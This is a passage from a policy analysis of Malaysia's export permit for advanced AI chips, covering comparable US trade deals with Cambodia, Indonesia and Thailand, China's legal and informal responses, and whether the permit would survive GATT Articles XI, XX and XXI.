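Cambodia signed on the same day as Malaysia but got more room to refuse. In the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia*, the article on import restrictions also protects the country's "sovereign interests". MITI attributes Cambodia's better terms to its status as a least developed country. Malaysia could ask for similar wording, since Article 7.3 lets either side request changes.

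Indonesia's agreement is the most specific. Its main text, in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), resembles Malaysia's, but an annex nearly prescribes a host permit. The annex requires Indonesia to restrict unauthorised exports, re-exports and domestic transfers of goods subject to the EAR. An exporter must present BIS authorisation or show that it needs none (World Trade Institute). The second option covers shipments that need no US licence, for which Malaysia's directive has no clear provision. The agreement also ties Indonesian law directly to US decisions and commits Indonesia to share export data with US authorities. Analysts quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US tariff deal tests Indonesia's free and active doctrine* (2026) warned that the deal could limit the country's strategic autonomy.

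Thailand still has time to negotiate. USTR's *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 framework mentions only cooperation on export controls. CNA's *Thailand to seek US tariff cut after reaching key terms* reports that lawyers need about two months to finish the text, which then goes to the cabinet and parliament.

### China's response

China does not appear to have publicly criticised Malaysia's permit, but it did object to the trade agreement. In late November 2025 its commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had serious concerns about parts of the text, and asked Malaysia to consider its own long-term interests. Earlier that year the ministry had threatened countermeasures against any country that made a deal with the United States at China's expense.

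Beijing reacted much more strongly to the November 2026 rule. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's cooperation with other countries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Both statements targeted the United States, and neither threatened Malaysia.

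One reason for the difference may be the amount of computing power at stake. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected smuggling to supply only 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, far less than rented data centres abroad (*US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, The Business Times, 2026). The permit can affect only the smuggled share. Chinese officials would also find it awkward to complain that a neighbour was stopping falsely declared cargo.

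Companies face a more direct risk from Chinese law. Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze assets held in China by people or organisations behind such measures, and ban transactions with them. In May 2025 the commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce US restrictions on Huawei's AI chips might be breaking this law.

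Suppose a Malaysian property group owns a data centre in Johor and shopping centres in Shanghai. It refuses to lease data-centre space to a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba after BIS puts the subsidiary on the Entity List. Alibaba could argue in a Chinese court that the group helped to enforce a discriminatory US measure. The group could answer that the tenant is a Singaporean company and that the Malaysian government had instructed the group to refuse the lease. Article 12 has no express exception for such instructions, and the court could enforce a judgment against the group's Shanghai properties.

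A freight forwarder with no business in China faces much less risk. An exporter that only applies for a Malaysian permit also faces much less, because the permit requirement applies to every destination. The risk grows when a company refuses a Chinese customer and cites US law as the reason.

Separate Chinese rules from 2021 could affect Chinese-owned operators in Malaysia. The rules let the commerce ministry forbid Chinese companies from complying with foreign laws that improperly restrict their business with third countries. An operator might then have to choose between disobeying the ministry and losing its supply of American chips, although it could ask the ministry for an exemption.

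China can also apply pressure without a lawsuit. In 2017 the South Korean company Lotte gave land to its government for a US missile-defence system. Chinese authorities then closed dozens of Lotte's shops in China, citing fire safety. Lotte was cooperating with its own government, as a Malaysian data centre would be.

### GATT Article XI: is a permit a trade restriction?

China could also bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which both countries belong to. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids members from restricting exports to each other except through duties, taxes and charges. The ban specifically covers restrictions imposed through export licences.

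The closest precedent is a GATT case about Japanese semiconductor exports, which also involved a deal with Washington. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would monitor the prices of semiconductors it sold abroad. The European Economic Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had broken Article XI. Japan's arrangement with Washington did not excuse the breach, which included delays of up to three months in issuing export licences for countries other than the United States. The panel described the licensing as "non-automatic" because approval did not simply follow from a complete application.

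Malaysia's permit is also non-automatic. Officials can refuse it on national security grounds, and exporters have to give 30 days' notice. A panel would probably consider the permit a restriction. The same is true of most dual-use export controls, including China's, so the outcome of a case would depend on the exceptions.

Malaysia's permit requirement also covers goods in transit, for which GATT Article V guarantees freedom of passage. Malaysia would therefore need a GATT exception to require a permit even for a server that only changes planes in Kuala Lumpur.

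Malaysia cannot defend the permit under GATT Article XX(d) by arguing that it secures compliance with the EAR, which is US law. The article allows measures that are necessary to secure compliance with "laws or regulations". In a 2006 dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the WTO's Appellate Body held that these words refer to the domestic law of the country that invokes the exception.

### GATT Article XXI: whose security counts?

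Article XXI(b) allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Article XXI(c) allows action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

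The United States argues that only the member invoking the WTO's security exception can judge whether it applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, as long as Russia did so in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect those interests.

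The security exception in trade law covers a state's own essential security interests, and a permit designed to protect American security does not obviously protect Malaysia's. A treaty ally could argue that a threat to its partner is a threat to itself, but Malaysia, as a non-aligned country, has disclaimed that argument and would have to name an interest of its own. Its maritime dispute with China in the South China Sea might be the most persuasive legally, but citing it would do the most diplomatic damage. It would be safer to cite the need to keep criminal networks and weapons programmes from using Malaysian ports, since the 2019 panel included internal public order among a state's essential interests.

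Malaysia would still have to fit the permit into one of the categories. It could hardly call its relations with China, its largest trading partner, an emergency. The military category would cover chips for a Chinese missile institute, but it would be hard to apply to chips that an online shop wants for training a shopping assistant. The UN Charter category may fit best, because Malaysia's export control law implements Security Council Resolution 1540.

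The weapons condition in Malaysia's directive therefore has an advantage in trade law, because it ties the permit to a UN duty. Moving the chips to the Strategic Items List would help prosecutors but leave Malaysia with a weaker answer to a WTO complaint about refused civilian sales. Malaysia could reduce this problem by publishing reasons for refusal that concern its own security, but it might then have to approve some sales that the US government wants it to stop.

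China may never bring a WTO case against Malaysia's permits, although it began one over the US chip controls in December 2022. A ruling against Malaysia could encourage challenges to China's own export licences for critical minerals. A dispute would also take years, whereas China could put informal pressure on Malaysian exporters immediately.

### Whether neutral wording helps

A rule based on chip performance also covers Chinese-designed accelerators, which gives Malaysia a better defence against the charge that it enforces US law. MITI weakened that defence by referring to chips "of US origin" in its press statement.

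Neutral wording offers less protection under trade law. Article XI of the GATT applies to export restrictions whatever the origin of the goods, and the GATT's ban on discrimination also covers treating destinations differently. If MITI approved every shipment to Japan and refused comparable ones to China, China could complain about the decisions even if the text mentioned neither country. Chinese officials can also see that the thresholds match the American ones.

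Malaysia could replace the requirement to attach a licence with a request for authorisation from any government whose re-export rules apply to the goods. That would be more even-handed, but Beijing might then ask for the same help. In October 2025 China announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them under a truce with Washington. Malaysia would need to decide in advance whether it would check Chinese licences too.

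### A regional standard

A common permit standard would make it harder for China or the United States to single out one host country. The natural forum for agreeing on one is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). If its members used the same thresholds and forms, smugglers would gain less by moving from Johor to Batam or Bangkok, and a company with data centres in several countries would only have to learn one procedure. Governments could also negotiate together for a way to be removed from the US list of high-risk countries.

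ASEAN has no common control list for dual-use goods, and it makes decisions by consensus. Some members have close ties with Beijing and few AI chips, so they have little reason to accept a standard that looks American. Others compete for the same data centres. Members' trade agreements with Washington also differ, so a standard that satisfied Cambodia's case-by-case commitment might fall short of Indonesia's. Indonesia would also need a law that allowed it to apply the standard.

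Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could start sharing permit information without the rest of ASEAN, since the November 2026 rule covers all four. They would not have to agree on which sales to China to allow. When Malaysia issued a permit for servers bound for Jakarta, for example, it could send the serial numbers to Indonesian customs, which would confirm that the servers had arrived. ASEAN members already exchange some customs documents electronically, so the technical work would be modest. It would be harder to persuade each government to tell its neighbours when servers had gone missing, because the same information could lead Washington to tighten its licensing.
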